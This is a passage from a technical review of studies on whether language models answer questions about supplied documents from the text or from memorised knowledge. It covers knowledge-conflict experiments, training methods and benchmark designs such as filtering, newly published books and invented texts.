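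The results in *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) also suggest that the type of name may matter. Gu and colleagues built two matching collections of encyclopedia-style pages, one about real entities and one in which Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. Without any pages, the six models had an F1 of about 20 on questions about the real entities and close to zero on the same questions about the invented ones. When the models received ten pages, including all the ones they needed and some irrelevant ones, they did as well or better on the questions about invented entities. Gu and colleagues suggest that stored facts about the real entities distracted the models.

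This contradicts a general familiarity effect. Two possible reasons why *SynthWorlds* and *MemoReason* disagree are natural-sounding names and how the two studies produced their texts.

### Flaws introduced by editing

*MemoReason* edits a real text, so any damage from the editing is in the fictitious version. Gu and colleagues instead had a language model write the invented pages first, from a list of facts, and then convert them into pages about the real world. Any awkwardness from the conversion would make the real version harder.

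The Velanthor text replaces the Fifth Republic with the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council", which it then calls a semi-presidential system. A council isn't a system of government, so a careful reader might wonder what the passage means.

The results on the extractive questions are suspicious in a similar way. The published figures imply that GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered all 100 extractive questions with changing answers on the original texts, yet it failed on 78 of the 1,000 fictitious versions. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, failed on only 39. If the fictitious texts were merely harder to read, the stronger model should have done better. Some of the altered texts or their reference answers may be faulty, or GPT-OSS-120B may have been quicker to decide that an odd text did not settle the question. In one audit, the researchers found and corrected 15 subtly problematic questions, about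 1.4% of the set at the time.

Reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same help show whether editing made the fictitious texts harder in general. If it had, models should have lost points on these questions too. Claude lost only 1.7 points, GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.4, and only three of the nine models had a statistically significant fall. General damage from editing therefore can't account for most of the fall on questions with changed answers. But recall isn't the only remaining explanation. Questions with changed answers also require the model to copy strange names and calculate with new numbers, and mistakes in the templates are more likely to make their reference answers wrong.

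Wu and colleagues' data show roughly how much rewording can lower a score. They took another 300 passages from HotpotQA, first replaced the key words, which changed the facts, and then translated the text into Chinese and back. GPT-4's F1 was 78.6 on the originals, 70.5 after the replacement and 67.3 after the translation. GPT-3.5's fell from 72.4 to 66.8 and then to 60.2, so it lost more from the translation than from the new facts. Wu and colleagues attribute the second fall to the loss of the original sentence structure, which a model might have memorised, but clumsier sentences would also lower the scores.

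The direct control is to give both versions to people. Jiang and Ferraro had three graduate students answer questions with the original names and with the replacements, and accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points. Two of the three had not seen the series, so they had no memory of it to draw on. The result is good evidence that the renamed questions still made sense. It doesn't show that any fall in the models' scores must come from verbatim memory, as Jiang and Ferraro conclude, because models may have trouble with unfamiliar names that people don't have. Another control is to put a document through the same editing process without changing its facts, which would measure the effect of the editing alone.

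### Models that notice the change

A model may also read an altered statement and correct it, as some did in *LV-Eval*. Its answer then looks the same as one recited without reading. This problem is worse for counterfactual documents than for fully fictitious ones, where the model has little to correct. To reduce the problem, *MemoReason* tones down phrases that could only describe one real person, such as "the greatest sprinter", before giving that person an invented name.

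Testers can catch the remaining cases by grading what the response says about the text as well as its final answer. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) does this in a different setting, where researchers secretly swap a word in a model's own reply and let the model continue. Graders record separately whether the model remarks on the odd word and whether it still answers the question correctly. For an altered document, a response such as "the text gives 1949, but the Fifth Republic dates from 1958" would show that the model had found the passage. Many tests, including *MemoReason*, ask only for the answer, so they can't show whether a model that answered from memory had also found the passage.

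### Four hundred words and a whole book

The texts in *MemoReason* average about 2,300 characters, or roughly 400 words. A model can easily find the relevant sentence in so short a text, so it has little need to rely on memory. It misses the relevant passage much more often in a novel of 200,000 tokens, and if it remembers the plot, it can answer from memory instead. Direct recall could therefore be common in long-document tests even if it is rare in *MemoReason*.

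Familiarity may also matter more when the model has to search. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, a separate program retrieved pages for the model, whereas in others the researchers supplied the right ones. With retrieval, the advantage of the real world over the invented one was 4.0 points larger than with no pages for GPT-5-mini, and 1.3 points larger for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The program had found fewer of the right pages about the invented entities. A long-context model does its own searching, so the same thing may not happen, but we can't tell from a 400-word text whether it does.

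## When does memory win over a document that is present?

To see whether a model follows a text or its memory, researchers make the two disagree. A knowledge-conflict experiment has three steps:

1. Ask the question with no text and record the model's answer. Asking in several wordings shows whether the answer is stable.
2. Supply a text that gives a different answer, and ask again.
3. Count how many responses match the text, how many match the recorded answer and how many match neither.

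A tester who doesn't first check whether a model can answer without the document can wrongly conclude that the model used the text instead of its memory. In *Memory vs. Context?*, the GPT-2 models never gave a book's real author after the prompt had named a false one. But they couldn't name the real author without the false statement either, so they had no memory that conflicted with it.

### Why the early models ignored the text

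Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions with a passage that contained the answer and replaced every mention of the answer with something else, usually of the same type. In their example, the altered passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. Asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answers Germany. They summarised such results as a memorization ratio:

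M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of responses that give the original answer and p_s the share that give the substitute. Responses that match neither drop out. If 20 of 100 responses give the original answer, 50 give the substitute and 30 give something else, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%.

They fine-tuned T5 models on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Their main model's ratio was 29.5% on altered versions of the training questions. The ratio rose with model size, from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

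These figures are out of date, and they mostly reflect models repeating answers from the questions they had just trained on, rather than general knowledge. On test questions whose answers did not occur in the training set, the ratio was only 1.5%. The models had also learned to rely less on the passages, because a search program had supplied the training passages and many lacked the answer. The worse the search results in training, the more often a model later ignored the text. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a model that had trained with several passages per question, and found ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

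The model relied on memory more when the substitutions were crude. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name, which turns the passage into nonsense, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. A human reader might reasonably reject such a passage too. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. In its own tests with a single source, four of five models followed the text 94% to 100% of the time, however certain they were of the answer they had learned.

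*Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between the document and a model's memory had little effect on tasks that need little stored knowledge, but substantially hurt performance on tasks that need a lot. It also warns that a language model used as a grader can be biased by its own memory. When grading answers about the edited Orwell, such a model might mark "Mr Dunmore" wrong because it remembers Mr Charrington.

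### Two people called Wang Nan

When given a single short passage that makes sense, then, models nearly always answer from the text. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether that changes when the passage is part of a long input. They asked each model questions from WhoQA, a dataset about people and works that share a name, without providing any text, and kept only the names for which the model gave one consistent answer. Because models have learned different facts, each model got its own set of 300 examples, called I-WhoQA.

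Mistral 7B, for instance, answered "table tennis player" to all five wordings of a question about Wang Nan's occupation. One version of this test item supplies a paragraph that agrees with that answer, about the table tennis champion. The other supplies a conflicting paragraph about another Wang Nan, a speed skater who competed at the 2010 Winter Olympics. Fu and colleagues then lengthened the input with irrelevant text, to about 30,000 tokens for Mistral 7B and 120,000 for Llama 3.1 8B, and changed nothing else.

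Both paragraphs are about real people, so this design avoids the clumsy editing found in altered documents. But it makes questions ambiguous, because "table tennis player" is a true answer about one Wang Nan and the question doesn't specify which Wang Nan is meant.

Both models did worse on the conflicting version. The gap between the versions grew with input length and reached 10 points for Llama 3.1 8B. On the conflicting version, the share of answers from memory also rose with length, but it stayed at or below about 15% in the published plots. Even with very long inputs, the models answered from the text far more often than from memory.

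Fu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory as the input grows. That is true of the answers, but it leaves open whether the model found the paragraph and overrode it, or failed to find it and fell back on memory. Suppose the model uses the paragraph with probability r, and otherwise gives the remembered answer with probability m. Then

agreeing score = r + (1 − r)m

conflicting score = r

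gap = (1 − r)m

If m is 0.8 and r falls from 0.98 to 0.88 as the input gets longer, the gap widens from 1.6 points to 9.6, even though the model never rejects anything it finds. The agreeing score falls only from 99.6% to 97.6%. An ordinary benchmark on familiar texts resembles the agreeing version, so memory could hide most of a decline in a model's ability to find information in the text.

Some evidence counts against such a simple account. In a standard retrieval test at lengths up to 131,072 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B averaged at least 98.8% at finding an inserted sentence. But the question in that kind of test repeats the sentence's wording, which makes the search easier, whereas the paragraph about the speed skater never uses the word "occupation".

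Both models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. A larger current model is probably better at finding answers in the document, which would shrink the gap, but it has also memorized more that it can use when it doesn't find them.

### Better retrieval, worse recall

Fu and colleagues also tested the models with only irrelevant text, using questions that each model had answered consistently from memory when given no text. Exact match in the published plots was only roughly 50% to 70% for Mistral 7B and 20% to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a similar result from 2024, in which an unrelated passage made six models disregard the learned answer in over 60% of cases. A model's score without a document can therefore overstate how much it will recall when given a document that lacks the answer.

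A change that improves retrieval can make this problem worse. Models represent how far apart two pieces of text are, but they see few very large distances in training. A technique called STRING replaces those distances with smaller, more familiar ones. Fu and colleagues applied it to both models and tested them on two kinds of HotpotQA question. STRING raised scores where the text had the right answer and memory had the wrong one, but lowered them where memory was right and the text was related but unhelpful. It also lowered scores when the text was wholly irrelevant.

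Fu and colleagues call this a trade-off between retrieval and recall. Their evidence comes from one technique and two small models, with as few as 93 questions in one condition. Still, a benchmark whose documents always contain the answer would measure the gain from STRING but not the loss.

The Hybrid Needle-in-a-Haystack test requires a model to use both its memory and the text. The usual needle-in-a-haystack test hides a made-up statement in a long text and asks about it. The hybrid version hides a statement about an author's favourite thing, then asks for the favourite thing of the person who wrote a given book. If the book is *The Stranger*, the model has to recall that Albert Camus wrote it and then find the sentence about him.

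If the text contains only one such sentence, a model can skip the recall and copy the only favourite thing mentioned. Fu and colleagues therefore added up to three decoy sentences about other authors. The scores below are the percentage of the reference answer's words that appeared in the response.

| Model | Hybrid test, no decoys | Hybrid test, three decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 97.8 | 58.1 |
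| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.7 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.0 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.2 | 98.9 |

Three of these models also took the ordinary needle test, and all scored above 98 with three decoys. So the decoys lowered scores mainly when the model had to work out whom to look for.

Fu and colleagues infer that Qwen models get better at combining the two abilities as they grow, and that Llama models hardly improve. The Llama comparison is weak because it used only five examples for the 8B model and two for the 70B, although each hidden statement was placed at many depths and lengths. They also chose books whose authors Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B knew, but did not check whether the other models knew them.

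The scores also depended on the limit on answer length, which was 64 tokens for the results in the table. With a limit of 32 tokens and no decoys, Qwen2.5 72B scored only 64.0, because its responses tended to begin with a statement that the text did not contain the answer, and the limit cut them off before the answer appeared.

### Famous facts and fluent lies

Other experiments use much shorter prompts to isolate what makes a model answer from memory. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Across 62,992 combinations of country and false capital, models were more likely to give the true capital when the country appeared often in the training data, when the false capital was an often-mentioned city, and when the model was larger.

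Yu and colleagues also changed a model's answers by altering a single attention head, one of the many small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. When they reversed and scaled the output of one head in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the model gave the false capital 88% of the time and the real one 4%. However, *Memory vs. Context?* notes that later work found such heads switching roles when the conflict changed slightly.

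*Memory vs. Context?* repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and added five other kinds of fact. Fame still mattered for most of the models. Pythia 12B gave the real capital for 11% of prompts about the least-mentioned tenth of countries and 75% about the most-mentioned tenth. For Qwen3 32B, the figures were 11% and 9%. Qwen3 trained on far more text, so it may have learned the capitals of obscure countries as well as those of famous ones. The estimates of how often each country is mentioned come from general word counts, which may also not match Qwen3's training data well.

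Replacing the bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the text's answer by 0.01 to 0.57 across models (median 0.19). For Qwen3-Base 8B, the probability rose from 0.39 to 0.97. With the passage, 27 of the 31 models gave the text's answer at least 90% of the time, close to the rates in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. Repetition may account for part of the gain, since just stating the false capital twice raised the rate to between 85% and 97% for every Pythia model.

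The wording of the question had an even larger effect. Qwen3 14B never gave the real capital in the question-and-answer format, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Testing a single prompt format therefore can't establish whether a model tends to follow the text or its memory.

An answer that matches the text isn't always evidence that the model read it, either. The researchers added "not" to the statement, making it "The capital of Poland is not London". The smallest Pythia model rated the false capital as likelier than the real one in 97% of these prompts, compared with 96% without the "not", so it was apparently repeating the last city it had seen. For Pythia 12B, adding "not" cut the rate from 51% to 9%.

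### Does length favour memory?

*Memory vs. Context?* also varied the distance between the false statement and the question, which allows a rough comparison with Fu and colleagues. In Pythia 2.8B, placing a 128-token passage about plant cells between the two raised the rate of answers from the text from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same passage often lowered that rate. It fell by 28.2 percentage points in Qwen3 4B and 38.8 in Ministral-3 Base 3B, and the rate of answers from memory rose by the same amounts.

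The effect of position was just as inconsistent. With 512 tokens of true statements about other capitals, Pythia 1.4B followed the false statement 29.6% of the time when it came first and 7.8% when it was in the middle. With the plant-cell passage, Pythia 2.8B followed the false statement 92.5% of the time when it came first, but only 40.7% when it came immediately before the question. Moving the statement closer to the question did not make the models follow it more often.

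The newer study does not reproduce the steady drift towards memory that Fu and colleagues found, but it hardly contradicts that finding. Its longest filler was 1,024 tokens, under 1% of the longest input given to Llama 3.1 8B, and the comparison across all 31 models used only 128 tokens of filler. It also tested one-sentence falsehoods instead of whole paragraphs, and had the models continue raw text without the chat format that many of them were trained on. Answers were capped at ten tokens, which left the reasoning models no room to reason.

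The subject of the filler may matter more than its length. Adding more statements about other capitals made nearly all the Pythia models answer from the text less often, whereas adding the plant-cell passage made the larger ones do so more often. A real novel is more like the statements about capitals, because the text around any fact is about the same people and places. If the pattern holds for current models, tests with irrelevant filler will understate how often models answer from memory when given a real long document. Results on *MemoReason*'s partly altered texts, which mixed real and invented details, hint at a similar difficulty.

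### Training a model to follow the text

Training also affects how much a model relies on memory over the text. Longpre and colleagues added passages to their training set in which the answer had been replaced, and marked the replacement as correct. The memorization ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. The model lost some memorised answers, and exact match on the unaltered training questions fell from 70.9% to 64.9%. But it got better at reading answers from the text, and exact match on test questions with new answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%.

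*DisentQA* (Neeman et al., 2022) trained T5 to give two answers to each question, one from the text and one from memory. Given a passage in which Freddie Highmore was the first person on the moon, the model should answer "Freddie Highmore" from the text and "Neil Armstrong" from memory. The training data combined ordinary, altered, empty and random passages. For empty and random passages, the correct text-based answer was "unanswerable".

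With altered passages, the 11-billion-parameter model's text-based answers were right 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a model with ordinary training. With unaltered passages, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.1%, or about 17 of 1,365 questions. This overstates the drop, because the grader rejected some correct answers, such as "Napoleon" for "Napoleon Bonaparte". A model that trained on the same data but gave only one answer did equally well on altered passages, so the improvement came from the data, not the two-answer format.

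Oddly, the model did better on altered passages than on real ones. Neeman and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to spot unnatural text. If it finds answers by noticing what looks out of place, that skill will not help it read ordinary documents.

The memory-based answers were much weaker. They were correct for 31% of questions with an empty passage, and for only 7% of those whose answers had not appeared in training. They also depended on the passage, although answers from memory should not. Their accuracy was 75% with the original passage and 45% with an altered one. When Robert Remak replaced Sigmund Freud in a passage about the founding of psychoanalysis, the model gave Remak as both its memory-based and its passage-based answer.

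*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) offers a larger set of altered training data, with 99,094 examples from SQuAD and TriviaQA. A program finds the name, date or number that answers a question and replaces it with a random one of the same type. Ju and colleagues did not train or test a model on this data, so its benefits and drawbacks are not yet known.

Two of the printed examples give some cause for concern. One passage has the actor David Soul born in "Amritsar, Illinois". In the other, the correct answer was supposed to change from the Maldives to Sri Lanka, but the excerpt still names the Maldives. That may be a misprint, but if the data contains such items, a model trained on them would learn to ignore the text. All 200 items in the quality audit passed, but they came only from the SQuAD half, and both examples are from TriviaQA.

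### Models with few facts to remember

A more radical approach is to keep facts out of the model during training. *Knowledgeless Language Models* used a program to replace the names of people, places, organisations and works in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. The program left numbers and dates unchanged and missed an estimated 13% of the names. When the model is in use, the same program replaces the names in each question and passage, then restores them in the answer.

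These models recall almost nothing without a passage. With one, they do somewhat better than matched models that trained on ordinary text. The researchers varied how many of the detected names they replaced, in a 1.7-billion-parameter model:

| Names replaced in training | Average with no passage (%) | Average with a passage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 43.1 |
| Half | 20.9 | 44.5 |
| Three quarters | 9.0 | 47.3 |
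| All | 2.9 | 48.1 |

In the study's main results, the same model averages 50.6% and 55.6% with a passage. These figures don't match the first and last rows, but the gain is again five points.

Another of the study's experiments suggests that practice at tracking placeholders through a text may have contributed more to that gain than the missing facts did. The researchers took a model that had already trained on ordinary text and continued its training on anonymised text. Its average with a passage rose from 43.1% to 46.8%, which was most of the full gain. Its average without a passage fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, so it still knew most of what it had known before.

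The gain carried over to passages retrieved by a search program. On Natural Questions, another 1.7-billion-parameter model with anonymised training scored 44.9%, against 35.7% for its ordinary counterpart, and it declined to answer more often (19% against 11%). However, such a model is nearly useless when the search finds nothing. It also does worse on some tasks if the real names are left in. For example, accuracy at checking claims against evidence fell from 93.8% to 89.6%. The largest of these models had three billion parameters, and none was trained on more than 20 billion tokens, compared with the 36 trillion reported for Qwen3.

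## How can a benchmark be built so that the document is needed?

Training on anonymised text doesn't help test an existing model, so benchmark builders can only change the test. They have tried removing questions that models can answer without the document, choosing texts too new for models to have learned, inventing texts, and asking new questions about famous books.

### Removing questions that models can already answer

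A builder can run the document-removal test on every candidate question and drop the ones that models answer correctly without the document. *RECON* (Arya, 2026) applied this test to 1,604 questions about 24 long case files from criminal, medical and financial investigations. Arya gave three models each question without the case file and dropped the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of them answered correctly.

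None of those answers could have come from memory, because a program had invented the cases. Luck explains only some of the correct ones. The 392 single-choice questions have six options each, so if three models guessed blindly, at least two would be right on about 29 of them (7%), and the prompt let the models decline. The models probably worked out most of the others from the wording. For example, if a question asks for the order of events, anyone can tell that a laboratory received a blood sample before reporting on it. A no-document filter is therefore useful even when the document is fictional.

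*XL-DocBench* (2026) applied a similar filter to questions about real annual reports, regulations, clinical guidelines and other professional documents, which average 297 pages. Models proposed 3,550 questions. For each one, another model was shown only the question and rejected it if general knowledge, details such as the document's title, or the wording gave away the answer. This check rejected more questions than any other filter. After 194 experts had checked answers against the documents, 2,104 questions remained, and another 585 were then removed for being too easy.

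A model could still score 14.4% on the final 1,519 questions without opening a document, by declining every question. The documents don't contain the answers to 218 of them, and declining is the correct response to those. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, given page images, scored 22.9% overall but 88.3% on the unanswerable questions, which accounted for more than half of its correct answers.

Filters also become outdated, because they remove only the questions that certain models could answer from memory when the filter was run. In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo multiple-choice news quizzes from June 2022 to September 2024 without any articles. Its accuracy was higher on older news and dropped sharply for events after about March 2023, some months before its stated training cut-off. A filter that used this model would have kept many questions about later events, and a model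 trained a year later could answer them from memory. The builder can run the filter again with each new model, but each run shrinks the benchmark and makes old scores no longer comparable with new ones. *XL-DocBench* acknowledges that models may have trained on its public documents.

Filtering also shifts the mix of questions from well-known matters toward obscure details, as happened in the film study. Questions with wrong reference answers nearly always survive, because a model that gives the right answer from memory is marked wrong.

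The models used for filtering will also have scores on the remaining questions that understate how well they can answer without the document. A model that guesses at random on six-option questions is right 16.7% of the time. If Arya's rule is applied to the answers of three such models, each one's original guesses will be right on only 12.5% of the questions that remain. To check whether the filter worked, a builder should test a model that was not used for filtering.

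### Newly published books

A model can't remember a novel that came out after its training ended. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduces NoCha, a benchmark built from 67 books, 63 published in 2023 or 2024 and four classics. People who had read the books wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim about the same point in the story. In an example on NoCha's website, the true claim is that a character cannot work out what kind of portal a key opens, and the false claim is that she works it out.

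The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time. It earns credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so the chance level is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. This scoring penalises models that lean towards one answer, since a model that calls every claim true gets half the claims right but none of the pairs. With a simple prompt, Command R, an open-weight model, labelled 59% of individual claims correctly, above the 50% expected from guessing, but it got only 22.5% of the pairs, below the 25% chance level. Pairing does not prevent recall, though, because a model that remembers the plot can label both claims correctly from memory.

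GPT-4o had the best score in 2024, at 55.8%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 48.1%. Every open-weight model scored below chance. Readers hired to check 152 individual claims agreed with 97.4% of the labels, which corresponds to about 95% of pairs.

GPT-4o seems to have needed the books. When Karpinska and colleagues replaced each book with five excerpts of about 285 words, chosen by keyword search, it scored 28.2%, close to chance. With 50 excerpts, it scored 49.7%. But the prompt presented the excerpts as the evidence, which may have discouraged the model from using its memory.

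General knowledge may still have helped with the new books. The closed models averaged 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on fantasy and other speculative fiction. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can rely more on what they already know when a story takes place in the real world. They acknowledge that the claims about some genres may have been harder.

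NoCha gained 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024, according to Genie Lamp's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, a copy of the benchmark's website. In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o about 100 items from NoCha's public portion without the books. It scored 80.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that models have largely mastered the public portion, and argue that newer models will inevitably become familiar with recent books too.

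That prediction is probably right, but the 80.2% is not evidence for it. The public portion covers only out-of-copyright classics, because Karpinska and colleagues withheld the recent novels, and they had already tested GPT-4o in 2024. The result does show what will happen to the rest of NoCha once models have learned those books. If GPT-4o's errors on the two claims in a pair were independent, judging 80.2% of claims correctly would mean getting both right in about 64% of pairs, which is more than it scored on the main benchmark when given the books.

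Replacing the books is fairly cheap, since the original 1,001 pairs cost $3,330, including checks. But each update needs people who have read the new books, and scores from before and after an update are not directly comparable. Withholding the data keeps it out of training but also prevents outsiders from inspecting the claims or running their own no-document test. Copyright may also be a problem. Two Gemini models refused about 48% of the requests, and Karpinska and colleagues think copyright was probably the reason.

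### Invented texts

If the facts in a text are fictional, no model can have learned them elsewhere. The simplest way to get such a text is entity replacement, but it works poorly on famous novels. When Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from *∞Bench*'s novels with changed names, it identified both the original novels and the changed names. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o about 100 of that benchmark's four-option questions without the text, it answered 77% correctly.

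Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, propose a more thorough method called SeedRG. It starts from an existing question and the passages that answer it:

1. A language model lists the entities and the relations between them, as a graph. For a question about the nationality of a band's lead singer, the graph links the band to the singer and the singer to a nationality.
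2. The model replaces each entity with another of the same type that other models are unlikely to know. The Hurlingham Reggae Band becomes Mellow Vibes Harmony, and the answer changes from "Italian-Scottish" to "Galician-Welsh".
3. The program makes the same replacements in the question, the answer and the passages.
4. It extracts the graph again and discards the item if the structure has changed, since a longer or shorter chain of facts would alter the difficulty.
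5. It asks the new question three times without the passages. If any response is correct, it tries different replacements.

Liu and colleagues applied this to HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and QASC, a set of school science questions with eight options each. The table gives accuracy on the original questions, then on the SeedRG versions.

| Questions | Model | No document (%) | Evidence only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
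| HotpotQA | GPT-5 | 50.0 → 1.4 | 83.8 → 43.2 |
| HotpotQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9 → 13.5 | 93.2 → 73.0 |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1 → 4.1 | 81.1 → 51.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | GPT-5 | 62.9 → 11.4 | 82.9 → 57.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6 → 12.9 | 92.9 → 78.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0 → 5.7 | 81.4 → 57.1 |
| QASC | GPT-5 | 75.0 → 14.0 | 93.0 → 85.0 |
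| QASC | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0 → 17.0 | 99.0 → 86.0 |
| QASC | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.0 → 16.0 | 98.0 → 92.0 |

The no-document scores fell by at least two thirds in every case. On QASC they fell almost to the 12.5% expected from guessing. The samples are small, with 74 questions for HotpotQA, 70 for 2WikiMultihopQA and 100 for QASC. GPT-5's 1.4% represents one question, and Claude's 13.5% represents ten.

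Asking a model for unfamiliar material works much less well. Liu and colleagues also told a model to write new questions that nobody could answer from memory, about entirely different entities. The three test models still answered 18% to 53% of these without the passages. One of these questions was about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*.

Liu and colleagues say that SeedRG keeps the questions as difficult as before, but the evidence-only scores make that doubtful. Scores should fall somewhat, because the models can no longer use memory to answer questions they misread. If GPT-5 reads some of the HotpotQA answers correctly and recalls half of the rest, its original score of 83.8% implies that it reads about 68% correctly, yet it scored only 43.2% on the new version. Lost recall would therefore explain less than half of its fall, and the same is true for Claude and Gemini.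 This calculation assumes that a model is no more likely to recall answers to the questions it misreads than to others, which may be wrong. Still, the new questions probably became harder in some other way, or some of the altered passages no longer support the answers. The graph check would miss a passage that has the right structure but makes little sense.

### Generated news and coded puzzles

Glockner and colleagues invented the events as well as the names. For *NeoQA*, GPT-4o wrote 15 fictional timelines of ten events each, then 1,800 news articles about them. A program compared the names with Wikipedia to avoid well-known real ones. At each step, GPT-4o proposed several incompatible next events and the program picked one at random, to keep the story from resembling real events.

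Every question has seven options, including "unanswerable". The same question can appear with all the articles it needs or with one of them missing, in which case "unanswerable" is the right option. A model that always chose "unanswerable" would get every item with complete evidence wrong but still score about 81%, because that option is correct on 4,802 of the 5,959 test items. Scores on the answerable and unanswerable items therefore need to be read separately, as in *XL-DocBench*.

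Generated questions need a lot of checking. Glockner and colleagues discarded 1,122 of the answerable questions, or 42.5%, because GPT-4o couldn't answer them from the sentences it had supposedly based them on. This check removes faulty questions, but also sound ones that are too hard for GPT-4o. In a sample of 350 items that passed, the majority of three human annotators agreed with the reference answer on 94%.

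*NeoQA* describes its benchmark as free from the risk of contamination. This is true only while the articles stay out of training data, so the released files are encrypted.

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes nearly all meaning from the text. Its documents are logs of a game in which a player tries to identify a hidden Pokémon by asking about its attributes. The knowledge-free version replaces every name and attribute with a code, such as "Item_84" or "A1V1". The logs run from 32,000 to four million tokens. When the task was to deduce the hidden item from the shorter logs, GPT-4.1 scored roughly 30% to 40% with real Pokémon, while nearly all the models scored close to zero with codes.

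Fang and colleagues conclude that models had been relying on remembered links between Pokémon and their attributes. This is likely, since a player who knows the characters can guess the answer from a few clues. But hundreds of similar codes are also hard to keep apart, and the invented names in other tests may be too. A version with made-up creatures that have ordinary names and attributes would help separate reliance on memory from difficulty telling the codes apart.

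### Is invented text as hard and as natural?

Invented documents can be easier or harder than real ones. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on a standard needle-in-a-haystack test but 40.2% on NoCha. This is partly because NoCha claims often depend on events from all over a book, but even on pairs that needed only a sentence or two of evidence, the closed models averaged 59.8%. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that an inserted statement is easier to find because it is unrelated to the text around it.

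Much of the difficulty of Arya's case files lies in the questions rather than in reading the long text. A program generated every event and date, and language models turned each event into a paragraph, producing about 800 dated entries per case. The best model answered 22.4% of the questions correctly from the full case files, and the best score was still only 54.6% when the program's structured record replaced the prose. People given just the relevant extracts got 63.0% on a sample of 60 questions. In a separate check of 200 questions, the annotators' majority answer differed from the reference answer 13.7% of the time, so some of the difficulty may come from errors or ambiguity.

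Generated prose is also more uniform than human writing. Arya acknowledges that models trained on similar synthetic text may have an advantage, and that someone who knew the underlying format could write a program to extract the answers. A model that scores well on such files might not do as well in a real investigation, where witnesses ramble and records are incomplete.

### New questions about famous books

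Yu and colleagues still used famous novels in *PRELUDE*, but asked a new kind of question about them. Each item proposes a backstory for a character and asks whether it fits the book. In one, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, joins the Jesuits and studies an ancient medical text in India. The reference answer is that this contradicts the novel, because Faria never shows medical expertise and doesn't speak Hindi. No study guide discusses this question, so the model can't simply repeat an answer it has seen.

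DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote the backstories. Four people who knew the books well labelled 795 of them, spending about ten minutes on each one. By the researchers' count, 88% of the items need evidence from more than one part of the book.

To compare *PRELUDE* with existing story benchmarks, they gave GPT-4o about 100 questions from each without the text. They then calculated how much of the range between random guessing and human performance memory left unused:

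room left = (human score − no-document score) / (human score − chance level)

| Benchmark | Chance level | GPT-4o, no document | Human score | Room left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *∞Bench*, multiple choice | 25.0 | 77.0 | 100 (assumed) | 30.7 |
| NoCha, public portion | 50.0 | 80.2 | 97.0 | 35.8 |
| NarrativeQA | 7.1 | 36.1 | 64.3 | 49.3 |
| DetectiveQA | 25.0 | 50.5 | 94.0 | 63.1 |
| *PRELUDE* | 50.0 | 56.0 | 82.0 | 81.3 |

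*PRELUDE* is well ahead of the other four benchmarks, but its lead depends on which model is tested. On the 100 items that people also answered, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.7% without the books, which leaves only 42% of the range. Gemini would probably have done better on the other benchmarks too, so *PRELUDE* may still be the best of the five.

Knowing the book still seems to help. Yu and colleagues checked whether models gave valid reasons for their correct answers. Without the books, DeepSeek-R1 gave a correct answer with a valid reason on 47% of the items and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43%. A model without the book in its prompt has to remember some of the plot to explain why a backstory contradicts it, though for a backstory that fits, it might be enough to say that nothing contradicts it. When DeepSeek-R1 also received retrieved passages totalling about 20,000 tokens, it again scored 47%.

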